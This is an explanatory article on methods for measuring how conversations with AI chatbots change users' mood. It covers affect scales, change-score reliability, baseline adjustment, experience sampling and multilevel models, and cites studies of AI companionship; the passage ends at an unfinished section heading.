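# Measuring how chatbots change their users' mood: affect scales, experience sampling and physiological measures

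## What it means for a chatbot to change a user's mood

Psychologists use the word "affect" for how good or bad, and how activated or calm, a person feels. They have studied it for more than a century, using rating scales, questions that people answer several times a day, and sensors on the skin and chest. Media researchers adopted the same tools to study how films, television and social media affect their audiences, and researchers now use them to study conversational AI models such as ChatGPT. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of around 25% for the share of people who use AI for emotional support. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), a third of the 2,028 British adults surveyed had turned to AI for companionship, social interaction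 or emotional support in the past year.

Developers often replace these models, and a new version may be warmer, blunter or more flattering than the last. Anyone outside the product team who wants to know whether a new version leaves people feeling worse needs an audit, meaning a measurement that supports a stated claim about a particular model. Most of the difficulty comes from the claim, because "This chatbot lowers people's mood" could mean at least half a dozen things, some of them much easier to test than others.

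### Emotion, mood and wellbeing

Researchers have no agreed definition of mood or emotion, but they agree fairly well on how the two differ. Torkamaan (2023) collects the usual distinctions in *Mood Measurement on Smartphones*. An emotion starts quickly, lasts seconds to minutes, takes over a person's attention and is about something. A mood builds slowly, lasts from minutes to days, stays in the background and may not be about anything. For example, a woman who reads a rude reply may feel angry, which is an emotion, and still be irritable at dinner without quite knowing why, which is a mood.

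People often know what caused an emotion but may well not know what caused a mood, so users may be unable to answer the question "did the chatbot make you feel worse?" It is safer for an audit to ask how they feel and work out the cause by comparison.

Affect covers both emotions and moods, and momentary affect is the mixture of them a person feels at a given moment. Wellbeing is a person's condition over weeks or longer, which researchers measure with scales of life satisfaction, depression or loneliness. Momentary affect and wellbeing can differ. *Online validation of combined mood induction procedures* (Marcusson-Clavertz, Kjell and colleagues, 2019) attributes about half of the everyday variation in negative affect to changes within people from one moment or day to the next. A single low mood rating is therefore weak evidence about a person's wellbeing.

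Most researchers describe affect with two dimensions: valence, which runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal, which runs from calm to activated. The psychologist James Russell's circumplex model arranges feelings in a circle around these two axes. Excitement is pleasant and activated, contentment is pleasant and calm, anxiety is unpleasant and activated, and gloom is unpleasant and calm. Other researchers use axes of "positive affect" and "negative affect". Torkamaan explains that these describe the same space after a rotation.

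A description of mood change needs at least two dimensions, valence and arousal. *The Implications of Arousal Effects for the Study of Affect and Memory* points to experimenters who induced "happy" moods with bubbly music and with hypnosis and treated the results as equivalent, although hypnosis deeply relaxes people and bubbly music presumably does the opposite. An audit that recorded only valence would likewise treat a chatbot that agitates anxious users as equivalent to one that leaves them listless.

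### The mood that would have happened anyway

Suppose a man opens a chatbot after a bad day at work, rates his mood 4 out of 10, talks for 15 minutes and then rates it 6. The chatbot may not have caused the whole 2-point rise, because people tend to start such conversations when they feel low, and low moods tend to pass. If he had made tea instead, he might have reached 5.5, and the chatbot's contribution would then be half a point.

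Induced mood is that half point: the part of a change in affect that the conversation caused. Write Y(1) for his mood at a quarter past six if he has the conversation and Y(0) for his mood at the same minute if he does not. Then

induced mood = Y(1) − Y(0).

Nobody can observe a user's mood both with and without the same conversation, because he either has the conversation or he doesn't. More precise scales won't help, since they can't measure the mood he would have had otherwise.

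Random assignment solves this problem for groups. If a coin toss decides who talks to the chatbot, the two groups will be similar on average in everything that preceded the toss, including things the researchers didn't think to ask about, such as how bad the day was. The average mood of the people who did not talk to the chatbot then stands in for the missing Y(0) of the people who did. The difference between the group averages estimates the average induced mood, but not the induced mood of any particular person. Chance imbalances between the groups remain, but they shrink as the groups grow.

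*MEM-STRESS (2026)* was a field study of a stress-management chatbot that used data from a wearable device. Users rated their feelings before and after each session on the Self-Assessment Manikin, a row of cartoon figures for marking how pleasant or aroused they felt. Valence, the pleasantness rating, rose by about 0.5 points per session with this chatbot and about 0.8 with the control chatbot, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The before-and-after ratings alone would suggest that both chatbots improved mood, but the comparison gives no sign that the wearable data helped. Because every group used a chatbot, the study also doesn't show that either one improved mood more than sitting quietly would have.

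### Units, reliability and validity

Mood scales have no natural unit: one study uses nine cartoon figures, and another uses a line 100 millimetres long. To compare results across scales, researchers divide the difference between two average scores by the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance of individual scores from their average. An effect of 0.1 standard deviations means that the average person in the affected group feels better (or worse) than about 54% of the comparison group, if scores follow the usual bell curve. For an effect of 0.43, the figure is 67%, and for 1.32 it is 91%.

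Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that is not random measurement error. An unreliable scale spreads the scores out, which makes the standard deviation larger and every standardised effect smaller. The rule is simple:

observed effect = true effect × √reliability.

The eight-item joviality scale and the five-item sadness scale that Marcusson-Clavertz and colleagues used have typical reliability estimates of 0.93 and 0.87, so measurement error would shrink a true effect by only 4% to 7%. A scale with a reliability of 0.5 would shrink a true effect of 0.40 to 0.28, which a small audit could easily miss.

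A measure is valid if its score reflects what it is supposed to measure. Counting the exclamation marks in a user's messages is reliable, because two people will get the same count, but that count may have little to do with how the user feels. A subtler problem arises when a user gives a high mood rating because she liked the chatbot, which is different from feeling good. Kirk and colleagues found that users considered more relationship-seeking versions of a model more engaging and likeable, yet four weeks of AI use brought no discernible benefit to psychosocial health.

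### What the laboratory can do to a mood

Experiments designed to change people's moods are the best guide to how large an effect to expect from a chatbot. In 1968 Emmett Velten had people read sentences about themselves, such as "I have too many bad things in my life", and try to feel the mood each sentence suggested. A control group read neutral statements, such as one about Utah being the Beehive State. Other experimenters have since used film clips, sad or cheerful music, and the recall of personal memories. Westermann and colleagues reviewed eleven such methods in 1996 and found the largest effects for film clips.

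In the most comprehensive analysis, *The manipulation of affect*, Joseph, Chan and colleagues (2020) pooled 874 samples with 53,509 participants and found that mood inductions had an average effect of 1.32 standard deviations. Negative inductions worked better than positive ones, and increasing one kind of feeling tended to reduce the other. In *How effective are films in inducing positive and negative emotional states?*, Fernández-Aguilar, Navarro-Bravo and colleagues (2019) looked only at film clips, using 45 studies that also included a neutral stimulus. In a more modest study, *Inducing Positive Affect and Orientations to Happiness*, Mageras, McGinn and Quigley (2026) showed 166 people online a clip of two and a half to four minutes from a film such as *Dead Poets Society*.

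| Induction | Compared with | Change in standard deviations | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All methods, negative | Varies by study | 1.59 | Joseph and colleagues |
| All methods, positive | Varies by study | 0.91 | Joseph and colleagues |
| Film clips, negative (valence) | Neutral stimulus | 1.49 | Fernández-Aguilar and colleagues |
| Film clips, positive (valence) | Neutral stimulus | 1.22 | Fernández-Aguilar and colleagues |
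| Eight minutes of video and music online, sad | Neutral version | 1.28 | Marcusson-Clavertz and colleagues |
| Eight minutes of video and music online, happy | Neutral version | 1.35 | Marcusson-Clavertz and colleagues |
| One short happy clip online | The same people beforehand | 0.43 | Mageras and colleagues |

These effects are large, but there are reasons to expect smaller ones from chatbots. The experimenters chose their material for its emotional force and often told people which mood to aim for. Marcusson-Clavertz and colleagues tested two versions of the second half of their procedure, one with Velten's sentences and music, the other with music and an instruction to close one's eyes and get into the mood, and found no significant difference between them. Some participants may also just report the mood they think the experimenter wants. Among methods for inducing positive moods, jokes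 and music without mood instructions had effects below 0.5, according to Mageras and colleagues' breakdown of the 2020 meta-analysis, and an ordinary conversation about a spreadsheet or a recipe surely has less emotional force than a joke. If an audit reported that a routine software update had moved users' valence by a full standard deviation, it would be sensible to look first for a flaw in the design.

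Averages also hide people who did not respond. In *On the induction of depressed mood in the laboratory*, Clark estimated that 30% to 50% of people do not respond to Velten's sentences.

Induced changes in mood mostly last minutes. Gillies (2018), in *Trajectories of the Effects of Sad Mood Induction Procedures (MIPs)*, randomly assigned 401 students to seven minutes of sad music, a sad memory, both together, or a neutral version of one of these. The students marked their sadness on a 100-millimetre line straight afterwards and then every two minutes while they filled in a questionnaire. Immediately after the sad memory, 69% were at least 10 millimetres sadder than before it, and ten minutes later 23% were. For the music alone, the share fell from 45% to 22%.

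How long the sadness lasted depended on which comparison stood in for the missing Y(0). After ten minutes, the students who had recalled a sad memory were still significantly sadder than in their own earlier ratings, but they were significantly sadder than the neutral groups for only four minutes. Part of that gap may be statistical, since comparing people with themselves is a more sensitive test. But answering questions about one's dysfunctional attitudes for ten minutes might lower anyone's mood, and only the comparison with the neutral groups removes that effect.

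Arousal fades faster than valence. In *Inducing Sadness and Anxiousness through Visual Media*, Kuijsters, Redi and colleagues (2016) showed fifteen people the basement chase from *The Silence of the Lambs*. The viewers' ratings of pleasantness stayed below baseline for six minutes, while their arousal was no longer reliably raised after two minutes. The sample was tiny, but *Valence lasts longer than arousal* reports the same pattern with other film clips and a computer task. In *Duration of mood effects*, Monno, Nawa and Yamagishi (2024) used sentences, music and memories together and changed participants' mood as intended, but could no longer detect the change during the next task.

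An auditor who asks users about their mood an hour after a single conversation should expect to find little effect, even if the conversation had changed their mood when it ended.

### How a chatbot differs from a film clip

Everyone who watches *The Silence of the Lambs* sees the same chase, but no two users of a chatbot get the same text, so a study tests a version of a model together with everything people do when they use it. Researchers can separate the effect of the exchange from that of its content. In *Deflecting the Value Compass (2026)*, an experiment with 200 adults on personal values rather than mood, some participants discussed a dilemma with a live model and others read a fixed AI-written response to the same dilemma. An audit could use that design to test whether the exchange itself changes users' mood.

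The user also writes half the conversation. Sad people write sad messages and receive sad replies, so a correlation between gloomy conversations and gloomy users doesn't show which caused which. Users can change the treatment too, by telling a cold model to be warmer. To limit this, Kirk and colleagues varied warmth in their trial, known here as the Oxford-AISI trial, by changing the model's internal activations, which participants' instructions could not easily override. They produced five versions of one model, from cold to very warm, and randomly assigned people to them.

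Finally, people choose when to talk to a chatbot. In *PAIR (2026)*, a field deployment of a companion for regulating emotions, users started 55% of 1,093 sessions spontaneously, and the rest were morning and evening check-ins. Choice also affects how people experience the conversation. Shi and colleagues asked people whether they wanted to share an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then assigned the partner at random. Participants rated the AI above the human on empathy and enjoyment only if they had asked for the AI, even though its replies were equally empathic whether or not they had. These were ratings of the conversation rather than of mood, but they suggest that a trial that tells people when to chat may misjudge what happens when they choose to.

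An auditor can randomise which version of a chatbot each user gets and let users choose when to chat. But if one version draws people back whenever they feel low, its sessions will contain more low moments, and ratings taken at the end of sessions will make it look worse than it is. Ratings taken at times the version cannot influence avoid this problem.

### Claims an audit might make

The easiest claim to test is that users of one version of a chatbot feel worse, by some number of standard deviations, than they would have felt with another version. Researchers can test this directly by randomly assigning users to the two versions. To find out whether either version is better than no chatbot, they also need a group without one, and they have to decide what that group should do instead.

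Showing that the version lowers mood *for some users* is harder. An average effect of zero could mean that no one's mood changed, or that half the users' moods rose as much as the other half's fell. A trial that assigns each person only once cannot distinguish these cases by itself, but the auditor can use it to compare effects between groups named in advance, such as people who were already lonely. If the effects fade quickly, the auditor can also switch each person between versions at random many times and estimate an average effect for that person.

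Claims that a chatbot's effect on mood lasts need the most care, because they can mean two things. The first is that the mood from a single conversation persists, which the laboratory evidence gives little reason to expect beyond several minutes. The second is that many conversations add up, over weeks, to a change in wellbeing. Establishing this requires a trial that runs for weeks and measures wellbeing itself, since neither a seven-minute mood induction nor ratings at the end of each conversation can show it.

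## Affect scales given before and after a conversation

With random assignment, an auditor knows which averages to compare, but she still needs a number for how each user feels. It usually comes from having users rate their feelings just before and just after a conversation. *Measurement of within-person affect variation* (Brose et al., 2020) reviewed research published in the journal *Emotion* since 2005 and found no consensus on how to measure variation in a person's affect. The auditor therefore has to choose among instruments that each miss something.

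### Twenty words: PANAS

The Positive and Negative Affect Schedule (PANAS) is a list of 20 words. Watson, Clark and Tellegen (1988), in *Development and Validation of Brief Measures of Positive and Negative Affect*, chose ten positive words (attentive, interested, alert, excited, enthusiastic, inspired, proud, determined, strong and active) and ten negative words (distressed, upset, hostile, irritable, scared, afraid, ashamed, guilty, nervous and jittery). The user rates each word from 1 ("very slightly or not at all") to 5 ("extremely"). The ratings in each set add up to a separate score between 10 and 50.

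The instructions also specify the period to be rated. Watson and colleagues tried seven, from "right now" to "in general", and only "right now" suits a rating before or after a conversation. Mixing periods can easily create a false effect. Students' negative affect averaged 14.8 for right now and 19.5 for the past few weeks. If an auditor used the longer period at sign-up and the shorter one after the conversation, distress would seem to fall by almost five points even if the chatbot had no effect.

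Researchers often estimate a scale's reliability from how strongly the answers to its items correlate with each other, using a statistic called Cronbach's alpha. When people rated how they felt right now, alpha was 0.89 for the positive words and 0.85 for the negative ones. When 101 students repeated the ratings eight weeks later, the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.54 for the positive words and 0.45 for the negative ones. Such low correlations are acceptable in a measure of momentary affect, since people's feelings change over two months.

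In diary studies that Watson and colleagues describe, negative affect rose with stress, and positive affect rose with time spent around other people. A friendly chat might therefore raise the positive score and leave the negative one unchanged. Positive affect also rose through the morning and fell in the evening, so an auditor should make sure that users of both versions give their ratings at similar times of day.

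PANAS has no word for calm, relaxed, tired or bored, and it doesn't include "happy" or "sad". This is because Watson and colleagues wanted words that correlated with one of its two scores, positive or negative, and hardly at all with the other. They dropped "delighted" partly because it correlated with both. They treat calm as a low negative score, and sadness and lethargy as a low positive one. If a user arrives in fair spirits, with nothing much bothering her, and leaves deeply relaxed, her negative score can hardly fall. Her positive score may well fall because she feels less alert and active, so a chatbot that soothed her could appear to have depressed her.

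### Figures, grids and sliders

The Self-Assessment Manikin, which the stress-management study in the previous section used, replaces the words with cartoon figures. The first row measures pleasure and runs from a frowning figure to a smiling one. The second measures arousal, from sleepy to wide awake, and the third measures dominance, or how much in control the person feels, from a tiny figure to a very large one. Users mark a figure or the gap between two, usually on a nine-point scale. Bradley and Lang (1994), in *Measuring emotion*, compared these three judgments with 18 separate word ratings of the same pictures and found high agreement on pleasure and arousal, but not on dominance.

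The standard instructions for the manikin take more than 500 words, and Betella and Verschure (2016), in *The Affective Slider*, report that participants in their laboratory still kept asking what the drawings meant. Betella and Verschure designed two sliders with simple faces at the ends, unhappy to happy and sleepy to wide awake, and told people only to move them to show how they felt. In a test with 309 people, half rated photographs with the sliders and half with the manikin. The two groups' average ratings for each photograph correlated at 0.85 for pleasure and 0.86 for arousal. The two instruments therefore order photographs in much the same way, but the correlations are weaker evidence of how precisely one person can report her own mood, because averaging over several raters removes much of the error.

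The Affect Grid is a square of nine by nine cells in which the user marks a single X. Further right means more pleasant and further up means more aroused, so one mark gives two scores from 1 to 9. The corners are labelled stress, excitement, depression and relaxation. In *Affect grid*, Russell, Weiss and Mendelsohn (1989) give the example of someone who has just had a surprise that was neither pleasant nor unpleasant and might mark a cell above the centre. Russell and colleagues concluded from four studies with students that the grid's reliability was adequate. In *Validating the Affect Grid*, 474 people filled it in on several nights and answered separate questions about how positive, negative and aroused they felt. Each of the grid's two scores was strongly related to the matching questions and only weakly to the others. Kirk and colleagues used the grid before and after emotional conversations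 in the Oxford-AISI trial.

A single X on the grid can't record mixed feelings. Someone who is both relieved and sad after talking about a divorce can mark only one cell. Anger and fear also fall in the same corner, though an auditor might care a great deal which one a chatbot provokes.

Plain sliders are the shortest option. Cloos, Ceulemans and Kuppens (2022), in *Development, Validation, and Comparison of Self-Report Measures for Positive and Negative Affect*, had 153 people in Belgium rate 28 affect items ten times a day for two weeks. One slider, for the question "How do you feel right now?", ran from very negative to very positive. Others measured only positive or only negative emotions, starting from "none at all". The researchers calculated 14 scores from the answers and compared how much each varied within a person, how closely it followed good and bad events, and how well it matched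 people's depression and neuroticism. Single sliders generally did better than averages over many emotion words. This advantage is partly an artefact, because random error also makes a score vary, but the sliders that started from "none at all" also followed events most closely.

A single slider rating still contains considerable random error. *How do you assess the reliability of single-item ratings in ESM / EMA?*, by the makers of the survey app m-Path, describes a simple way to measure it. They had 91 people rate 12 emotions on 0–100 sliders, then repeated one of the questions seconds later in the same survey. The two answers differed by about 8 points. Error made up roughly 27% of the variation within a person, which implies a reliability of about 0.73.

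The format of a question also affects ratings, perhaps more than its wording does. Torkamaan asked 452 app users to rate the same past few hours using a ten-word version of PANAS and the Affect Grid, each presented as a classic form, as questions from a chatbot and as a touch-based graphic. Correlations between formats were 0.85 to 0.92 for PANAS but only 0.43 to 0.65 for the grid's pleasantness score. People rated the same hours about 0.7 standard deviations more pleasant with cartoon faces than when a chatbot asked them. This gap is larger than most effects an audit is likely to look for, so every user in an audit should get the same format on every occasion.

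### Why wellbeing scales can't register one conversation

Researchers often give wellbeing scales in the same trials and report them in the same tables. The WHO-5 has five statements, such as having felt cheerful and in good spirits, and people rate how much of the past two weeks each was true. The PHQ-4 has four questions about symptoms of depression and anxiety over the same period. On the eight-item UCLA loneliness scale, people rate how often they feel, for example, that they lack companionship, with no period specified.

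A 15-minute conversation takes up about a thousandth of a person's waking time in two weeks, so even a wonderful one should hardly change an honest answer about the whole two weeks. If WHO-5 scores jumped right after one conversation, the most likely explanation would be that people's current mood had affected how they remembered that period. These scales should be given at the start and end of a trial that lasts weeks, as Kirk and colleagues did.

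The period named in the instructions affects what PANAS measures more than the words do. Watson and colleagues found that when students used it to rate how they had felt over the past few weeks, the negative score correlated at 0.74 with a 58-item checklist of distress symptoms, so over that period PANAS is close to being a wellbeing scale.

### How reliable is a change?

Subtracting the first rating from the second seems the obvious way to measure a change in mood, but a difference is usually less reliable than the ratings it comes from. Suppose both ratings have the same variance, σ², and the same reliability, r, and that they correlate at r12. Error accounts for (1 − r)σ² of the variance of each rating. If the errors are independent, they add up in the difference, to 2(1 − r)σ². The total variance of the difference is 2(1 − r12)σ², because whatever the two ratings share cancels out. The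 rest is simple division:

reliability of the change = 1 − (1 − r)/(1 − r12) = (r − r12)/(1 − r12).

If each rating has a reliability of 0.80 and the two ratings have a correlation of 0.60, the reliability of the change between them is (0.80 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.60), or 0.50. Half of the variation in users' changes is then noise. If an auditor tests whether lonely users gain more from a chatbot, this noise will make a true correlation of 0.30 between loneliness and change look like 0.21 (0.30 × √0.50). *Piecewise latent growth modeling as the methodological standard for evaluation research* gives the general formula for two ratings that differ in reliability.

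Low reliability in change scores is a problem for telling users apart, but much less of one for comparing groups. Some methodologists therefore go too far when they conclude that nobody should use change scores. If a conversation lifts every user's mood by exactly five points, the true moods before and after correlate perfectly, r12 equals r, and the formula gives a reliability of zero. The average change is still a good estimate of the five points. As *Beyond classical metrics* explains, even a perfect measure gives unreliable differences when everyone changes by the same amount.

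### One user and a thousand users

An auditor or a worried parent may want to know whether a particular user's mood changed. *Clinical Significance* (Jacobson and Truax, 1991) proposed a test for psychotherapy patients, the reliable change index, which compares a person's change with the change that measurement error alone would produce.

On a 0–100 mood scale with a standard deviation of 20 and a reliability of 0.80, the typical error in one rating is 20 × √0.20, or 8.9 points. The typical error in the difference between two ratings is √2 times as large, or 12.6 points. Error alone would produce a difference of more than 1.96 times that only 5% of the time, so the threshold for a reliable change is about 25 points. A rise from 45 to 65 falls short of it. With the m-Path errors, the threshold would be around 20 points, which is hardly better.

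If a new version of a chatbot raised every user's mood by 2.5 points, a tenth of the threshold, measurement error would still cause about 42% of users to give a lower rating after the conversation than before it. About 39 in every thousand users would pass the threshold for a reliable improvement, compared with 25 if the version had no effect, and there would be no way to identify the 14 extra people.

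The same effect can be detected in group averages, because one user's overrating offsets another's underrating. If an auditor randomly assigns 1,000 people to each version and compares their average ratings after one conversation, the margin of error for the difference is about 1.75 points, so a difference of 2.5 points exceeds it. The auditor can therefore have good evidence that the new version improves mood by 2.5 points on average, even without evidence that it improved any particular user's mood.

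### Subtracting the baseline or adjusting for it

The comparison so far leaves out the rating from before the conversation. Including it makes the estimate more precise. One common method is to compare the groups' average changes in rating. Another, analysis of covariance, predicts each user's later rating from the earlier one and then compares how far each group ends up above or below the prediction.

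A change score subtracts the whole first rating from the second. If the two ratings have the same standard deviation and a correlation (r12) of 0.60, adjustment subtracts only 60% of the first rating, the part that helps to predict the second. Compared with ignoring the baseline, adjustment multiplies the variance of the estimated effect by 1 − r12², as *Stratification in small randomised clinical trials and analysis of covariance* sets out. Using change scores multiplies it by 2(1 − r12). The table converts these multipliers into the number of users an auditor would need in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 2.5-point difference, again with a standard deviation of 20.

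| Correlation between ratings | Later rating only | Change score | Adjusted for baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1,000 | 1,400 | 910 |
| 0.50 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 750 |
| 0.60 | 1,000 | 800 | 640 |
| 0.80 | 1,000 | 400 | 360 |

When the correlation between the two ratings is below 0.50, change scores are less precise than ignoring the first rating. In large samples, adjusting for the first rating is at least as precise as either alternative, and *Bias, precision and statistical power of analysis of covariance* recommends it as the default for randomised trials with one rating before and one after. *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment* found that most correlations between patients' questionnaire scores at baseline and follow-up lay between 0.4 and 0.6. Two mood ratings 15 minutes apart may well correlate more strongly, which would make the choice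 between change scores and adjustment matter less.

Change scores can also lead a company to announce that its chatbot helps the saddest users most, even if it does nothing. *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score* (Clifton and Clifton, 2019) shows that change is nearly always correlated with the starting point, usually negatively. If the ratings before and after the conversation have a correlation of 0.60, a user who starts 20 points below average will end up, on average, 12 points below it, a rise of 8 points even if the chatbot has no effect. Only a comparison with equally sad users in another group can show whether the saddest users benefit.

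### Where the ratings break down

All these calculations assume that a rating means the same thing each time someone gives it. But a user who remembers rating her mood at 60 fifteen minutes ago may repeat that number, and the errors in her two ratings are then no longer independent. Boredom can also distort ratings. Song and colleagues, who favour single questions for frequent surveys, warn that tired respondents become less thorough and may give the same answer to everything. Asking both groups questions equally often controls for the boredom they share. But if one version of the chatbot is more tiring, its users will still fill in the second form more carelessly.

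Some users start too near the end of a scale to move much further in that direction. Students' average negative affect on PANAS was 14.8 on a scale that starts at 10, so a chatbot that removed all distress could lower the average by only 4.8 points, while one that caused distress could raise it by up to 35. The negative score is therefore much better at detecting harm than benefit. A 0–100 slider has the same problem at the top, where a user who starts at 90 can't improve by 25 points. m-Path found that ratings near the ends of the slider contained less error, but that is partly because answers there have less room to vary.

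Translating a scale can change what its words convey. Cloos and colleagues used Dutch ratings of intensity to choose strong and mild emotion words, and they warn that the English equivalents may have different connotations. Aalto University's guide *Affect Grid* lists dependence on language among the method's weaknesses, although the grid has only a few labels. A scale has measurement invariance if people with the same feeling get the same score whatever their language or group. This fails if, for example, German speakers mark everything five points lower than English speakers. The two groups' averages then aren't comparable, but the difference between two chatbot versions within each group still is, because the five points cancel. Invariance also fails if a step from 50 to 60 stands for a bigger change in feeling in one language than in the other, and then even the sizes of the effects aren't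 comparable. An auditor who randomly assigns users to versions within each language can still say which version left that language's speakers feeling better.

Invariance could also fail between versions of a chatbot. If one version teaches its users to tell anxiety from irritation, they may start to use the words "nervous" and "irritable" differently, and their scores could change even if their feelings don't.

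### Liking the chatbot and feeling better

Companies already collect plenty of ratings of how much users enjoyed a conversation, but these measure what users think of the product rather than how their mood changed. Someone can like a chatbot that agreed with every complaint about her sister and still feel as miserable as before. She can also feel much better after a curt chatbot finds the error in her tax return, even if she dislikes the chatbot.

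In the Oxford-AISI trial, relationship-seeking versions of the model raised users' ratings of the model more than users' ratings of their own mood. On 100-point scales, users rated these versions 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more likeable than relationship-avoiding ones. Their mood after the conversation, adjusted for their mood before it, was only 2.5 points more pleasant with the relationship-seeking versions. Treating the engagement rating as a mood rating would therefore have made the effect look about three times as large. The comparison is rough, because everyone rated the model but only people who had emotional conversations rated their mood, and a point may not mean the same on each scale.

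Asking about mood before asking for a rating of the chatbot can help keep the rating from influencing the mood report. Kirk and colleagues had people mark the Affect Grid before they rated the model. Putting the mood question on a plain page outside the chat window is also safer, because a user who has just spent 15 minutes confiding in a chatbot may be reluctant to tell it that she feels worse. Torkamaan's users gave much the same PANAS answers to a chatbot as to a form, but they had not just had such a conversation.

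## Experience sampling in daily life

Ratings before and after a conversation describe about 20 minutes of a user's day. To learn about the rest, researchers use experience sampling, also called ecological momentary assessment. Several times a day, participants answer a few questions on their phones about how they feel at that moment. *Towards Understanding Emotional Intelligence for Behavior Change Chatbots* (Ghandeharioun, McDuff and colleagues, 2019) dates the method to the 1970s, when participants carried pagers. Because people report on the present, their answers depend less on memory than answers to an end-of-week questionnaire do.

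### When to ask, and how much

Prompts sent at random times give the most representative sample of a person's day. In *Objective risk and protective factors for momentary and daily loneliness*, participants received eight prompts a day for a week. An app divided the time from 8 a.m. to 10 p.m. into eight 105-minute blocks and sent one prompt at a random moment in each, at least 30 minutes after the last. This schedule keeps the prompts from bunching together while still making them too unpredictable for people to prepare for.

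Fixed prompts arrive at the same times every day. They are easier for participants to fit into their routines and suit questions about the day as a whole, but they reach people only at those times. Many studies combine fixed and random prompts. For 28 days, the adolescents in *Momentary Peer Acceptance* answered one survey on waking, one at bedtime and three at random times in the afternoon and evening.

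Event-triggered prompts appear when something happens, such as the start of a chat. Participants in *SENSE-7* (2025) talked to an AI model whenever they felt they needed its help, and filled in a ten-word version of PANAS before each conversation. This method covers every conversation, which random prompts don't. If a user chats once a day and gets eight random prompts a day, only about four prompts in a week will fall within the hour after a chat. But event-triggered ratings don't record how the user feels when she doesn't open the app, so an audit probably needs both kinds.

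Questionnaires have to be short. Kral, Wilson-Mendenhall and colleagues (2026), in *Development and validation of single-item experience sampling measures of wellbeing in teens*, recommend a few items that take about a minute to answer. The set in *Psychometric Evaluation of Ecological Momentary Assessment Items for Mood* has eleven statements, including "I feel cheerful", "I feel lonely" and "I feel relaxed". An auditor could use just sliders for valence and arousal, one question about loneliness, and a list of activities in the past hour. The list should include chatbot use among a dozen other activities to avoid revealing what the study is about.

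The auditor also has to decide how long each prompt stays open. If users can answer three hours late, they choose the moment themselves and may well wait until a quarrel or a deadline has passed. A window of 15 or 30 minutes keeps the moment random, but users miss more prompts.

### Separating people from occasions

Suppose a cheerful user has chatted shortly before 10 of her 100 ratings, and her mood averages 70. A gloomier user has chatted shortly before 50 of his 100, and his mood averages 50. Chatting changes neither user's mood. If a researcher pools all 200 ratings, the ones after a chat average 53 and the others 63, because the gloomier user supplied 50 of the 60 ratings that follow chats. The chatbot therefore seems to lower mood by almost ten points.

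*Ten Myths About the Effect of Social Media Use on Well-Being* illustrates the same confusion with television: unemployed and isolated people watch a lot of it, which is a difference between people and doesn't show that watching isolates anyone. To separate the two, researchers fit a multilevel model, which has one equation for occasions and two for people. Let yᵢₜ be person i's mood at prompt t. Let xᵢₜ be 1 if that person has chatted in the past hour and 0 if not, and let x̄ᵢ be the person's own average of x, meaning the share of prompts that followed a chat. Then

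yᵢₜ = aᵢ + bᵢ(xᵢₜ − x̄ᵢ) + eᵢₜ

aᵢ = A + C x̄ᵢ + uᵢ

bᵢ = B + vᵢ.

Subtracting x̄ᵢ is called person-mean centring. The cheerful user's occasions now score 0.9 after a chat and −0.1 otherwise, and the gloomier user's score 0.5 and −0.5. A chat still raises the score by 1 for both users, but each person's scores average zero, so they no longer reflect who chats more. C captures that difference by comparing the average moods of frequent and infrequent chatters. B is the average within-person effect, and vᵢ is how far one person's effect differs from it. In the example, B is zero, and C is −50 because the user whose share of prompts preceded by a chat is 40 percentage points higher has an average mood 20 points lower.

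Centring removes everything stable about a person, such as temperament or income, but not what changes from hour to hour, so B is still only an association, despite the word "effect". Comparing use and mood at the same moment also can't show which came first. According to *Bidirectional Associations of Adolescents' Momentary Social Media Use and Negative Emotions*, the vast majority of experience sampling studies of social media made this kind of comparison, and found no association. To study the order of events, a researcher has to relate chats to later moods, and moods to later chats.

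### From television to Instagram

Robert Kubey and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi brought the method into media research. In research reported in *Television and the Quality of Life* (1990), about a hundred working adults around Chicago carried pagers for a week and noted what they were doing and how they felt whenever the pager beeped. People watching television felt relaxed and passive. The relaxation tended to end when they switched the set off but the passivity lingered, a pattern that two ratings of valence would mostly have missed.

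Phones later let researchers collect enough answers to estimate a separate effect for each person, the bᵢ of the model. In *The effect of social media on well-being differs from adolescent to adolescent*, Beyens, Pouwels and colleagues (2020) prompted 63 Dutch 14- and 15-year-olds six times a day for a week to report how happy they felt and how they had used social media in the past hour. The adolescents completed 2,155 questionnaires. On average, they felt neither better nor worse after passive use (looking at posts without exchanging anything). But when the researchers estimated the link for each adolescent, 46% felt better after passive use, 10% felt worse, and for 44% the correlation lay between −0.10 and 0.10.

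If this is right, an average effect near zero can hide a tenth of users who feel worse afterwards. Critics, including Niklas Johannes and Matti Vuorre, have objected to sorting adolescents like this, and a rough calculation shows why. Each adolescent completed about 34 questionnaires, and a correlation from 34 observations has a standard error of about 0.17. Suppose every adolescent had the same true correlation, 0.06, about the average that Beyens and colleagues found. Chance alone would then put around 41% of the 63 calculated correlations above 0.10, 18% below −0.10 and 41% in between, which is close to the published split.

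Beyens and colleagues also tested whether letting the effect vary between adolescents made the model fit better, which is better evidence of variation than the split. The fit improved for passive use overall and for time spent looking at Instagram. In the other four comparisons, which covered WhatsApp and other measures of use, they found no significant differences between adolescents. In the two cases where the fit improved, however, a stricter criterion, the BIC, slightly favoured the model with one effect for everybody. Some real variation seems likely, but the percentages are much less certain than they look.

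In *Changing or stable?*, Pouwels, Beyens and colleagues (2024) followed 297 adolescents through two three-week periods, six months apart, with 126 prompts in each. The person-specific effects from the two periods correlated at only 0.05 to 0.25. They conclude that the effects changed, which is plausible, since there was a Covid lockdown between the two periods. But if every true effect had stayed the same and each period's estimates had a reliability of 0.25, the correlation would also have been 0.25. Comparing estimates from the odd and even days of a single period would help to distinguish real change from unreliable estimates, because the true effects should change little from one day to the next.

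Longer studies reduce the noise but haven't settled how many people experience negative effects. *Diverse platforms, diverse effects* analyzed 44,211 questionnaires completed by adolescents over 100 days and reports far more adolescents with negative effects than the earlier studies did. The noise is worse for chatbots, because a week of random prompts yields only about four ratings soon after a chat for someone who chats once a day. An auditor could estimate how widely a chatbot's effects vary between users but couldn't credibly identify the users it harms.

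### What researchers have asked chatbot users

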